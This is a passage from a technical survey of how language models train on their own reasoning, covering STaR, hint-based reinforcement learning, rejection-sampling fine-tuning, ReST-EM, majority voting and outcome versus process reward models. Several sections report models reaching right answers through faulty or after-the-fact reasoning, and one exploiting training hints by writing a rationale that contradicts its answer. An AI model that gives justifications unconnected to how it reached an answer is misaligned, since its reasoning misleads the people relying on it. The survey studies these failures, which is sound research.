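GPT-3 is about 30 times larger than GPT-J, so on CommonsenseQA the self-written rationales made up for nearly all of the difference in size. The STaR scores are slightly inflated because they are the best that any round reached on the development set. Zelikman and colleagues kept the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning as well as during sampling. When they removed the examples from fine-tuning, STaR without rationalization scored only 60.9%, hardly better than training on bare answers. Keeping the examples therefore added about eight points, and rationalization added fewer than four more.

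Rationalization added training examples, and training on these hinted explanations also seems to have helped the model solve other problems by itself. Without rationalization, the final model trained on rationales for 69.7% of the CommonsenseQA problems. With it, the model solved 78.2% without a hint and another 8.5% with one.

On GSM8K, hints supplied only 0.5% of the training problems, or about 37, and the gain of 0.6 points amounts to eight test problems. Knowing that an answer is 42 presumably reveals little about the four or five calculations behind it, whereas the justification for an answer like "grocery cart" is almost obvious. After dozens of rounds, the model still failed nine out of ten test problems.

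The third task was adding two numbers of up to five digits, with a written scratchpad that tracks each digit and carry. From the prompt alone, GPT-J got under 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with rationalization brought that to 32%, and 16 rounds brought overall accuracy to 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without scratchpads. Rationalization also let the model learn several lengths together, whereas without it the model did poorly on three-digit sums until it could do two-digit ones. Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training, and the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, though it had never trained on sums that long.

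### Lucky guesses and bad reasons

STaR needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. It did not work with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on addition.

STaR also needs problems that are hard to get right by accident. On a five-way choice, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and picking the option closest in meaning to the question succeeds about 30% of the time. If a model reasons its way to 20% of the answers and guesses the rest, it will score 36%, about what GPT-J scored at the start, and 44% of the rationales that pass the filter will accompany lucky guesses. With yes-or-no questions, that share would be higher. Addition problems are hard to get right by accident because a faulty scratchpad almost always gives a wrong sum.

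Zelikman and colleagues also tried replacing rationalization, which shows the model the correct answer, with more random sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7. The resulting models were consistently worse than those trained with greedy decoding alone. More of the right answers came from wrong reasoning, and on addition the scratchpads became increasingly nonsensical until the model stopped improving. That result may be specific to a weak model, since Singh and colleagues later sampled at 0.7 from much stronger ones and made large gains.

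Some of the rationales that reached correct answers on CommonsenseQA were very poor. For a question about where a small dog is likely to bark after a squirrel runs home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and that the answer is therefore a tree. It also often restated the question as a claim about the right option without giving a reason. On GSM8K, solutions with far fewer steps than the reference usually contained mistakes that happened to cancel out. One exception was a problem about how many bottles a house receives if a delivery man leaves half of each kind from a load of 180. The model divided 180 by 2, while the reference solution took seven steps because it counted cider, beer and mixed bottles separately.

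In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues left hints in part of the training data so that the model would not forget how to use them. The model learned that the option marked by the hint is always right and stopped connecting its reasons to its answers. For example, when asked where Billy was waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it explained that people wait for flights at airports, then answered "train station", which was the answer in the key.

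Crowdworkers found that training improved the explanations. On questions that the model answered correctly both before and after STaR, they were 30% more likely to rank the later rationale above the earlier one. They also preferred STaR's rationales to ones written by people, but this is weak evidence of quality because the human-written collection contained many poor explanations. The sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears in it more than 400 times. Even a sensible explanation may not show how the model reached its answer. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the model could choose an option immediately and then write a justification.

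Singh and colleagues reported a year later that rationalization produced many more false positives, meaning solutions with the right answer but the wrong reasoning, and they left it out of their own method. They based this on a preliminary experiment and gave no figures. The finding makes sense, though, because a model that has seen the answer can copy it to the end of any argument, so checking the final answer no longer filters out much. The problem is milder without hints, but it remains. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) points out that even an unaided correct attempt may include detours and redundant steps.

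### Hints return for problems a model never solves

Policy-gradient training learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, the same limitation that led Zelikman and colleagues to rationalization. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved fewer than half the problems in a common training set within 32 attempts each. Many researchers returned to hints in 2026 so that models could learn from the unsolved problems.

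Qu and colleagues used the opening of a human-written solution as a hint. They collected problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, and looked for the shortest opening that let it finish each one correctly at least once. They then ran reinforcement learning on an equal mix of these problems with and without the hint. Unlike STaR, their method leaves the hint in the prompt during training and relies on the skill carrying over to problems without it.

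| Training on the hard problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no hints | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| Imitating hinted solutions that passed the check | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| Imitating complete human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |

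The method in the fourth row is the closest to rationalization. It did worse than reinforcement learning without hints and lowered the model's AIME score by ten points. The comparison is a little unfair to STaR, because here the model had to imitate the human opening as well as its own continuation. The first row is above zero because a few attempts succeeded when Qu and colleagues tested the untrained model again, which is also why plain reinforcement learning could improve the model.

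Hints worked better than easier problems in Qu and colleagues' experiment. When they added about a thousand easy problems to 256 hard ones, pass@1 on the hard set fell from 13.6% to 2.2%, because training kept improving what the model could already do. With hints, it stayed at 14.0%. In a small test with one hard problem, adding a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly, while adding an unrelated one slowed it a lot. This may explain why easier graphs helped in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, where they were closely related to the hard ones.

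Qu and colleagues think practice with a hint helps a reasoning model solve problems without one because the model often goes back over the steps in the hint, and so learns to succeed from positions it could have reached alone. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to any of the given steps. It solved more problems with the hint but fewer without it.

Other groups changed the training objective so that what the model learns from hinted attempts carries over to the prompt without the hint. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta et al., 2026) applied an importance correction to hinted attempts, which STaR had left out, and gained an average of 3.9 percentage points over ordinary GRPO on mathematics benchmarks. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) deletes the hint, as STaR did. One term in its objective raises or lowers the log-probability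 of each hinted attempt under the plain prompt, in proportion to how far the attempt scored above or below a baseline. The hints only name techniques, such as "Pythagorean theorem", and come from a small model that does not have to solve the problem. With 8 attempts per problem, the method averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.7% for GRPO with 32 attempts.

Another approach is to withdraw the help gradually. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) began by placing two worked examples before half of the training prompts, then reduced that share to zero by the end of training. The success rate on problems in Q, a rare programming language, was 26.3%, compared with 5.0% for plain GRPO. On five puzzle tasks, the method beat GRPO with both models tested. When combined with RLOO, another policy-gradient algorithm, it greatly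 improved results on three tasks but worsened them on the other two. On one of those, matrix manipulation, the success rate fell from 8.7% to 1.7%.

STaR used the bare answer as its hint, which now looks like a poor choice for hard problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model teaches itself with extra information, ranks the final answer as the riskiest hint because the model may memorise it. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how this can happen in an artificial task, where a model trained to imitate solutions written with full hints solved 71.2% of the hard training problems but only 1% of hard problems it had not seen. In *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026), training conditioned on the answer scored 4.5 points below plain reinforcement learning in one comparison and 0.1 points above it in another.

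A hint that supplies a missing skill may work better. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) tested a model on 98 hard mathematics problems it had never solved, adding to each prompt a simpler subproblem that used an ability needed for the full solution. The model then solved 78 of the problems at least once. Because the experiment changed only the prompt, it shows that the model could solve most of these problems with a hint, but not how much it would retain after training.

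The model can also write the hints. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it uses the reference solution to write a hint for its own later attempts. Hints written during training gave average scores 0.1 to 2.9 points higher than hints prepared in advance. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* trains a separate hint-writer, which sees the solution and one of the model's failed attempts. The hint-writer gets more reward when the benefit of its hints is likely to last after the hints are removed.

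Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, kept the idea of rationalization but stopped training on the hinted text. The model attempts a problem without help. A copy of the original model then reads the same attempt with the reference solution in its prompt, and training moves the model's next-token probabilities toward the copy's. In a simpler version, the token tₙ at position n earns the reward

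log p(tₙ | problem, solution, earlier tokens) − log p(tₙ | problem, earlier tokens).

The feedback on a token is positive where knowing the solution makes that token more likely. STaR gives every token of a successful rationale the same credit and learns nothing from a failed one, while this method gives feedback on each token even when the attempt is wrong. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score on three competitions from 37.1% to 42.5% after 100 steps, while GRPO never passed 37.7%. At 8 billion parameters it scored 63.4%, slightly below GRPO's best of 64.0%, and training past 100 steps could make performance collapse. Zhao and colleagues add that if the model can't understand a problem, the copy of the model that sees the solution can't give useful feedback either.

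## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning: many samples per problem

STaR collected at most one solution per problem in each round. Zelikman and colleagues had tried random sampling, but it made their 6-billion-parameter model worse. A year later, openly available models were much better at school mathematics. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and called their method rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT).

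### One hundred attempts at each problem

RFT runs the loop once.

1. Fine-tune a base model on the human-written solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems.
2. Have this model write 100 solutions to each of the same problems, at a temperature of 0.7.
3. Discard any solution with a wrong answer, or with a calculation that Python finds to be wrong.
4. Compare the equations in the remaining solutions, and keep one solution for each distinct list of equations.
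5. Add these to the human solutions and fine-tune the original base model on the combined set.

The Python check removes some solutions that STaR would have kept, in which two arithmetic mistakes cancel out. Step 4 treats solutions that differ only in wording as the same, but it treats 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different, because the model should learn that the order doesn't matter. For LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, this step reduced the number of correct solutions per problem from about 53 to about five. Training on this smaller set gave similar accuracy to training on all the correct solutions, and did better on three of four models.

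Yuan and colleagues ran the method on five models. The last column gives accuracy after training on samples pooled from several models.

| Model | Correct samples out of 100 | Distinct solutions per problem | Human solutions only | With its own samples | With pooled samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 53.3 | 5.25 | 35.9% | 41.7% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 60.8 | 5.19 | 41.6% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
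| LLaMA-13B | 62.5 | 5.26 | 43.0% | 49.1% | 52.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 71.6 | 5.29 | 50.0% | 54.8% | 55.4% |
| LLaMA-33B | 88.7 | 2.78 | 54.6% | 54.5% | 57.9% |

The four smaller models gained about five or six points from their own samples, but the 33B model gained nothing. It produced the most correct solutions but the fewest distinct ones. Yuan and colleagues think it had memorised the human solutions in step 1 and mostly repeated them in step 2. Raising the temperature to 1.0 gave 4.77 distinct solutions per problem, still fewer than the smaller models produced at 0.7. Sampling from this model was too slow for them to search for a better setting.

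Pooling the samples of the four smaller models gave 12.84 distinct solutions per problem, and adding the 33B model's samples raised this to only 13.65. LLaMA-7B gained 7.6 points from pooling, while LLaMA2-13B, the strongest of the four, gained 0.6, so some of LLaMA-7B's improvement probably came from imitating stronger models. But the 33B model also gained more than three points, even though most of the new solutions it trained on came from weaker models. The greater variety of solutions is the most likely explanation for this gain. The benefit of variety has limits, since a 65B model gained nothing from the four smaller models' samples.

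More sampling brings diminishing returns, since a grade-school problem has only so many solutions. LLaMA-7B produced 2.93 distinct solutions per problem with 25 samples, 3.94 with 50 and 5.25 with 100. Yuan and colleagues concluded that RFT is worth doing because it takes little compute, but that better pretraining matters more. Sampling from LLaMA-7B took 10 GPU-hours, while pretraining it took 82,000. Base models have since improved a lot. The larger base model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) scores 92.6% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning, with eight worked examples in its prompt.

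### Filtering as expectation-maximization

Singh and colleagues showed that "filter, then imitate" is a case of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting a model when some of the data is hidden. Here, the hidden data is the successful attempt.

Take a single problem, where p(y) is again the probability that the model writes attempt y and r(y) is its reward of 1 or 0. The chance of success is

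P = Σ r(y) × p(y),

where the sum covers every attempt the model could write. Training should raise P, or equivalently log P, but nobody can compute a sum over all possible texts. EM gets around this by introducing a second distribution over attempts, q, for the model to imitate. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) turns P into an average under q:

P = Σ q(y) × [r(y) × p(y) / q(y)].

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

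log P ≥ Σ q(y) × log r(y) − Σ q(y) × log[q(y) / p(y)].

The right-hand side is a lower bound on log P. Its second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero when they are equal. EM raises the bound in two alternating steps.

**The E-step** keeps the model fixed and picks the best q. Since log 0 is minus infinity, q must assign zero probability to wrong attempts. The first sum is then zero, because log 1 = 0, and the best q is the distribution over only correct attempts that is closest to p. This distribution is q(y) = r(y) × p(y) / P. The model's filtered samples follow it, so filtering carries out the E-step. With this q, the bound equals log P exactly.

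**The M-step** keeps q fixed and changes the model to raise the bound. Only the term Σ q(y) × log p(y), the average log-probability of the attempts that passed, depends on the model, so this step is ordinary fine-tuning on those attempts.

Because the bound equals log P when the M-step begins, raising the bound raises log P by at least as much. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time, writing one correct solution with probability 6% and another with probability 4%. The E-step turns these into 60% and 40%. A model that imitated this distribution perfectly would solve the problem every time after one round. Real training falls well short of this because it uses a limited number of samples and the same parameters have to fit thousands of problems. The guarantee that log P will rise also covers only the problems in the training set.

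### What more rounds added

Singh and colleagues called their version ReST-EM and tested it on PaLM 2, a family of Google models. They drew 32 solutions for each of 7,500 MATH problems, and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a set of coding problems with unit tests. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. Without a limit, a MATH problem that the model solves 90% of the time would contribute about 29 solutions, and one it solves 10% of the time about three. Chaudhry (2026) used no such limit on a set of counting problems in *Is it RL or Data?*, and only 595 of the 7,961 samples kept came from the hardest third of the problems.

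On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.94 points for PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, it rose by 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S*, a code variant, and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. Larger models gained slightly more, whereas RFT had stopped helping at 33 billion parameters. One likely reason is that MATH and APPS are harder than GSM8K, so the larger model had more left to learn. Another is that Singh and colleagues took their first samples from a base model that had not been fine-tuned on human solutions to the same problems. Neither team tested these explanations.

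"Beyond Human Data" compares repeating the loop with sampling more at the start. One round on MATH with three times the usual number of solutions per problem brought PaLM 2-L to 40.3%, while two ordinary rounds reached 41% and three reached 41.9%. Three rounds used about the same amount of sampling as the single larger round but scored 1.6 points higher, or about 80 of the 5,000 test problems, presumably because the later solutions came from a better model. The team did not repeat the runs to measure how much such scores vary by chance.

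The second round of training on APPS made the model worse on both the APPS test problems and the 164 programming problems from Chen and colleagues, even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising linearly. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has less than a third as many training problems as MATH. The filter can't prevent this, because a memorised solution passes the check as easily as one the model worked out. Starting each round from the base model helped somewhat. Continuing to train the previous round's model gave similar results on APPS but much worse results on Chen and colleagues' problems.

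Repeated filtering can also make a model's solutions less varied. In the example above, the solution with a probability of 4% has only a 28% chance of appearing among 8 samples. If it doesn't appear, fine-tuning on the other solutions usually lowers its probability, so it is even less likely to appear in the next round. With 100 samples it has a 98% chance of appearing, which is one reason to draw many samples. Keeping one copy of each distinct solution, as RFT does, also helps by giving rare solutions the same weight as common ones.

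ReST-EM raised PaLM 2-L's pass@k at every k tested, so within that range it did not narrow the set of problems the model could solve. The improvement was usually largest at k = 1, so training mostly made the model more reliable on a single attempt. Singh and colleagues add that a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k may remain, in which case there are still many problems the model can solve in several attempts but often not in one.

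Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions also gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on human ones, in a comparison on about 5,000 MATH problems with one solution for each. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway. PaLM 2-S did even better when it trained on solutions from PaLM 2-L than when it trained on its own.

### Four versions of the loop

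ReST-EM is named after ReST, an earlier Google DeepMind method for machine translation from *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023). Translations have no answer key, so ReST uses a learned reward model to score each one between 0 and 1. In the Grow step, the current model writes many translations of each sentence. In the Improve step, the model trains on those that score above a threshold. ReST repeats the Improve step on the same translations with rising thresholds, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, before generating new ones.

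On a German–English benchmark, the average reward-model score, multiplied by 100, rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step and to 83.1 after two. These figures may overstate the improvement, since the same reward model was used to select the training data and score the results, but human raters also preferred ReST's translations to the starting model's. ReST becomes ReST-EM when the reward can only be 0 or 1. Every threshold in between then selects the same samples, so the Improve step needs to run only once per batch.

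Singh and colleagues compare their method with STaR, RFT and ReST in a table of yes-or-no features. The version below adds some details from the original papers and corrects one entry, because RFT does sample from a fine-tuned model.

| | STaR | RFT | ReST | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First samples come from | base model | fine-tuned model | fine-tuned model | base model |
| Attempts per problem | one, greedy | 100, random | many, random | 32 or 64, random |
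| Check | answer key | answer key and arithmetic | learned reward model | answer key or unit tests |
| Retries with the answer shown | yes | no | no | no |
| Human solutions in the training set | no | yes | yes | no |
| Each round trains | base model | base model | previous model | base model |
| Rounds | until accuracy levels off | one | one or two | three on MATH |

All four methods generate attempts, filter them and train the model to imitate what is left, although their differences matter in practice, as the results with restarts and repeated rounds show. Singh and colleagues fit several other methods into the same framework. Expert iteration uses a tree search in the E-step instead of random sampling. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) and iterative maximum likelihood run both steps on small batches instead of the whole training set. By the end of 2023, researchers had given much the same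 procedure at least half a dozen names, so a new name is weak evidence that a method is new.

### Majority vote in place of an answer key

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) ran one round of the loop without an answer key. They relied on an observation from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) that when a model answers a question many times, the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, and the amount of agreement indicates how confident the model is.

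"Large Language Models Can Self-Improve" had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, answer each training question 32 times, then kept every solution that reached the most common answer. One question asks for the cost of a \$10 appetizer and four \$20 entrees with a 20% tip. Two of the three sample solutions shown in the paper reach \$108. The third forgets the appetizer and reaches \$96, so it is discarded.

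| GSM8K accuracy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 56.5% | 73.5% |
| Majority vote | 74.4% | 82.1% |

After training, a single answer was almost as accurate as a majority vote over 32 answers had been before. The reasoning steps were important, because training on the majority answers without them raised single-answer accuracy to only 61.6%. When the model wrote its own practice questions based on ten real ones, the method worked less well but still raised single-answer accuracy to 66.2%.

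The model can end up training on its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that wrong majority answers tended to have fewer votes. Each vote for the majority answer supplies one training solution, so these errors carry less weight. But if the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, voting will reinforce it, whereas checking against an answer key would remove those solutions. Training also made the model's output less varied. The best temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2, which Huang and colleagues attribute to lower entropy, meaning that the model concentrated its probability on fewer continuations.

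*Semantic Voting* (2025) reports that others have since used majority votes as the reward in policy-gradient training. The main restriction, it notes, is that votes can be counted only when answers can be matched exactly, which works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for essays.

### Rejection sampling in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning has not replaced this method. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard way to train agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The attempts now often come from a stronger model than the one being trained. For *Marathoner* (2026), Kimi K3 attempted tens of thousands of computer tasks, and the developers fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the 40,820 runs that succeeded.

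When the training data comes from a stronger model, imitating that model may matter more than filtering out its failures. Slinko and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software projects. Training on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs raised its success rate from 7.0% to 28.5%, and training on the successful runs alone raised it to 30.9%. The best result, 32.2%, came from keeping the failed runs but not training on the steps that another model had marked as harmful. This recovers some of the data that rejection sampling discards, which in their collection would have been the 61% of runs that failed.

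Filtering can be essential when a model learns from its own runs. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 on five benchmarks before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on its unfiltered runs cut the average to 0.205, while fine-tuning on the filtered runs raised it slightly, to 0.421.

Rejection sampling also prepares models for later training or combines the results of earlier stages. *ActICL* (2026) first fine-tuned each model on about 4,000 of its own successful runs to teach it the format for using tools. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robotics and other physical tasks, used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. Its developers generated solutions with the model from the first stage, filtered them, and trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the rest. They did not train directly on the attempts from the reinforcement-learning run because these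 mixed sound and spurious reasoning and covered too narrow a range. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) included a similar stage.

DeepSeek has since adopted another way to combine what separately trained models have learned. For *DeepSeek-V4*, it trained more than ten specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single model then wrote its own attempts and learned to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. As in Zhao and colleagues' method, this model gets feedback on every token it writes.

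## Grading answers and grading steps: outcome and process supervision

STaR, RFT and ReST-EM check answers only during training. A new problem has no answer key, so if a model writes a hundred solutions and twenty are correct, some other method has to pick one of the twenty. Majority voting works when the correct answer is the most common one. In 2021, before any of those three training methods existed, Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to recognise correct solutions, using data that included the incorrect solutions that rejection sampling throws away.

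### Ranking a hundred attempts

Cobbe et al. (2021) fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, stopping after two passes through the data because further training made the model's solutions too similar to one another. The model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a second model, the verifier, learned to predict which ones reached the right answer. For a test problem, the first model writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. Researchers now call this best-of-N selection.

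With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The verifier therefore improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. It also required more computation per problem, since writing 100 solutions with the small model takes over three times as much computation as writing one with the large model.

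The verifier's judgement seems to have been fairly shallow. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers relied on rough cues. Accuracy rose as the verifier was given more solutions to choose from, up to about 400, and then fell. A larger set of solutions is more likely to include a wrong one that the verifier scores highly.

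A verifier that made a prediction after every token eventually beat one that judged only the finished solution, perhaps because it had to assess the reasoning along the way instead of just memorising answers.

### Two ways to label one solution

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared this kind of verifier, an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM), with a process-supervised reward model (PRM). An ORM learns from labels that record whether the attempt reached the right final answer, while a PRM learns from labels at each step that record whether the steps so far are correct.

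In one of their problems, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use in two days? A model correctly answered 12, but wrote in its reasoning that there are "2 days in a day".

| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | correct | correct |
| There are "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | incorrect |
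| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

Conversely, if a model reasons correctly for five steps and makes a mistake in the sixth, the outcome label marks all six as incorrect.

Training minimises the same loss for ORMs and PRMs, −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)] summed over the labels, where y is the label (1 or 0) and r is the reward model's probability that the label is 1. But partway through a solution, an ORM's score estimates the chance that the attempt will end in the right answer, while a PRM's score estimates the chance that it contains no mistake so far.

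### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Uesato and colleagues worked with a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and tried three versions of expert iteration.

- With final-answer filtering, the model writes 96 solutions per problem and trains on ones that reach the right answer. They identify this with STaR, although STaR took one greedy attempt and gave hints.
- With an ORM, the model trains on whichever of its 96 solutions the ORM scores highest.
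- With a PRM, the model writes 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM picks one, and the model continues from there, for up to 15 steps.

Annotators marked the first major mistake, if any, in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels for training the PRM. Some runs started with fine-tuning on GSM8K's human solutions, and others with the base model and five worked examples in its prompt. Annotators then looked for faulty steps in solutions with correct answers.

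| Training | How the system picks from 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, final-answer filtering | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions only | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Prompted model, final-answer filtering | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompted model, ORM selection | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions only | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
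| Human solutions, then final-answer filtering | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions, then ORM selection | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM selection | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows compare outcome and process training in their purest forms, since imitating a human solution supervises every step. The two models got nearly the same share of answers wrong, although the filtered model learned from only a few human-supplied tokens per problem, those of the answer, and the imitation model learned from hundreds. But one in five of the filtered model's correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with about one in nine of the imitation model's.

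Uesato and colleagues report a lowest error rate of 12.4% for training on final answers and 3.8% for the best process-based method. But the 12.4% applies only to the model that started from a prompt. With the same filtering, a model that started from human solutions had an error rate of 3.7%, so good examples at the start helped at least as much as grading steps during training. The error rates are also rough, since the 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

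On held-out solutions, the ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. It is probably easier for a model to detect a step that looks wrong than to work out the right answer internally and compare it with the solution's. This would explain why selecting training solutions with an ORM cut faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. The ORM's closer agreement with step labels may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps rarely lead to right answers. In a field where bad behaviour often leads to good outcomes, an ORM would learn to score it highly.

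### 800,000 step labels

About six months later, step labels clearly outperformed outcome labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model of GPT-4 to write solutions to MATH problems with one step per line. People then marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first negative one. The labelers knew the correct final answer but were not given a reference solution, which could have biased them toward one method. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

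Most of the solutions chosen for labelling were wrong ones that the current PRM rated highly. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so labelling them is more informative than labelling obviously wrong solutions. In an experiment with smaller models, this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the PRM's probabilities for its steps. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, and if one step drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. Picking the highest-scoring of many solutions solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. The PRM was well ahead of both majority voting and the ORM, which was only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM got 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting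 61.3%.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so this comparison was not quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Models trained on step labels did better at every training set size. Labelling whole solutions with the large PRM also worked better than labelling them with the answer key, because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Part of the advantage of step labels over ordinary outcome labels therefore came from catching these solutions, and the rest came from showing where the first mistake was.

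Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and around eighty times as many step labels as the GSM8K experiments, which may explain why GSM8K showed so little difference. They think the number of labels matters most, since in their results a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Most attempts at hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so marking an attempt as wrong adds little information, and the ORM has to infer which step was wrong.

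"Let's Verify Step by Step" did not use either the outcome or the process reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Its results show that a process reward model is better at choosing among finished solutions, but not whether it also provides a better reward for reinforcement learning.

### Step labels without people

Few groups could pay for 800,000 human judgements. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) produced step labels automatically from the answer key. To label a step, the method cuts the solution off after that step and has a model called the completer finish it N times. The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any do and 0 otherwise. If three of eight completions succeed, the step gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1.

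On 160 hand-labelled steps, hard labels from four completions were right 86% of the time. More completions made hard labels worse, for the same reason that pass@k rises with k. If the completer recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, the mistaken step has a 34% chance of being labelled correct after four completions and a 57% chance after eight.

Wang and colleagues also trained models with PPO, using the PRM to give a reward at the end of every step. For Mistral-7B, accuracy changed as follows.

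| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO, reward from an ORM | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO, reward from the PRM at every step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

PPO with step rewards scored about two points higher than PPO with an ORM. Both rewards came from learned models. No PPO run used the answer key itself, the reward DeepSeek later used to train R1 on mathematics. The PRM also became less useful for grading the model once it was trained. After PPO, picking the model's MATH solutions with the same PRM worked less well than majority voting.

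Labelling still took a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution needs 80 completions at eight per step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduced the number of completions by using binary search to find the first mistake. The search tests the middle step, then moves to the earlier or later half, so ten steps need only about four tests.

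A deeper problem is that completions measure whether a solution can still succeed, not whether its latest step is correct. A step can therefore be mislabeled when a strong completer recovers from a mistake or a weak one fails after a correct step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by training similar PRMs on labels from different sources. The last column gives scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. The score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions and has a maximum of 100.

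| Source of step labels | Solutions | Accuracy picking the best of 8 | Finding the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model asked to judge each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite having the least data, and the one trained on labels from completions was the worst. The order nearly reversed for picking answers, and no PRM beat a plain majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that PRMs often gave their lowest score to the final answer, so they behaved much like ORMs. The usual test had hidden this because it rewards picking right answers, however they were reached.

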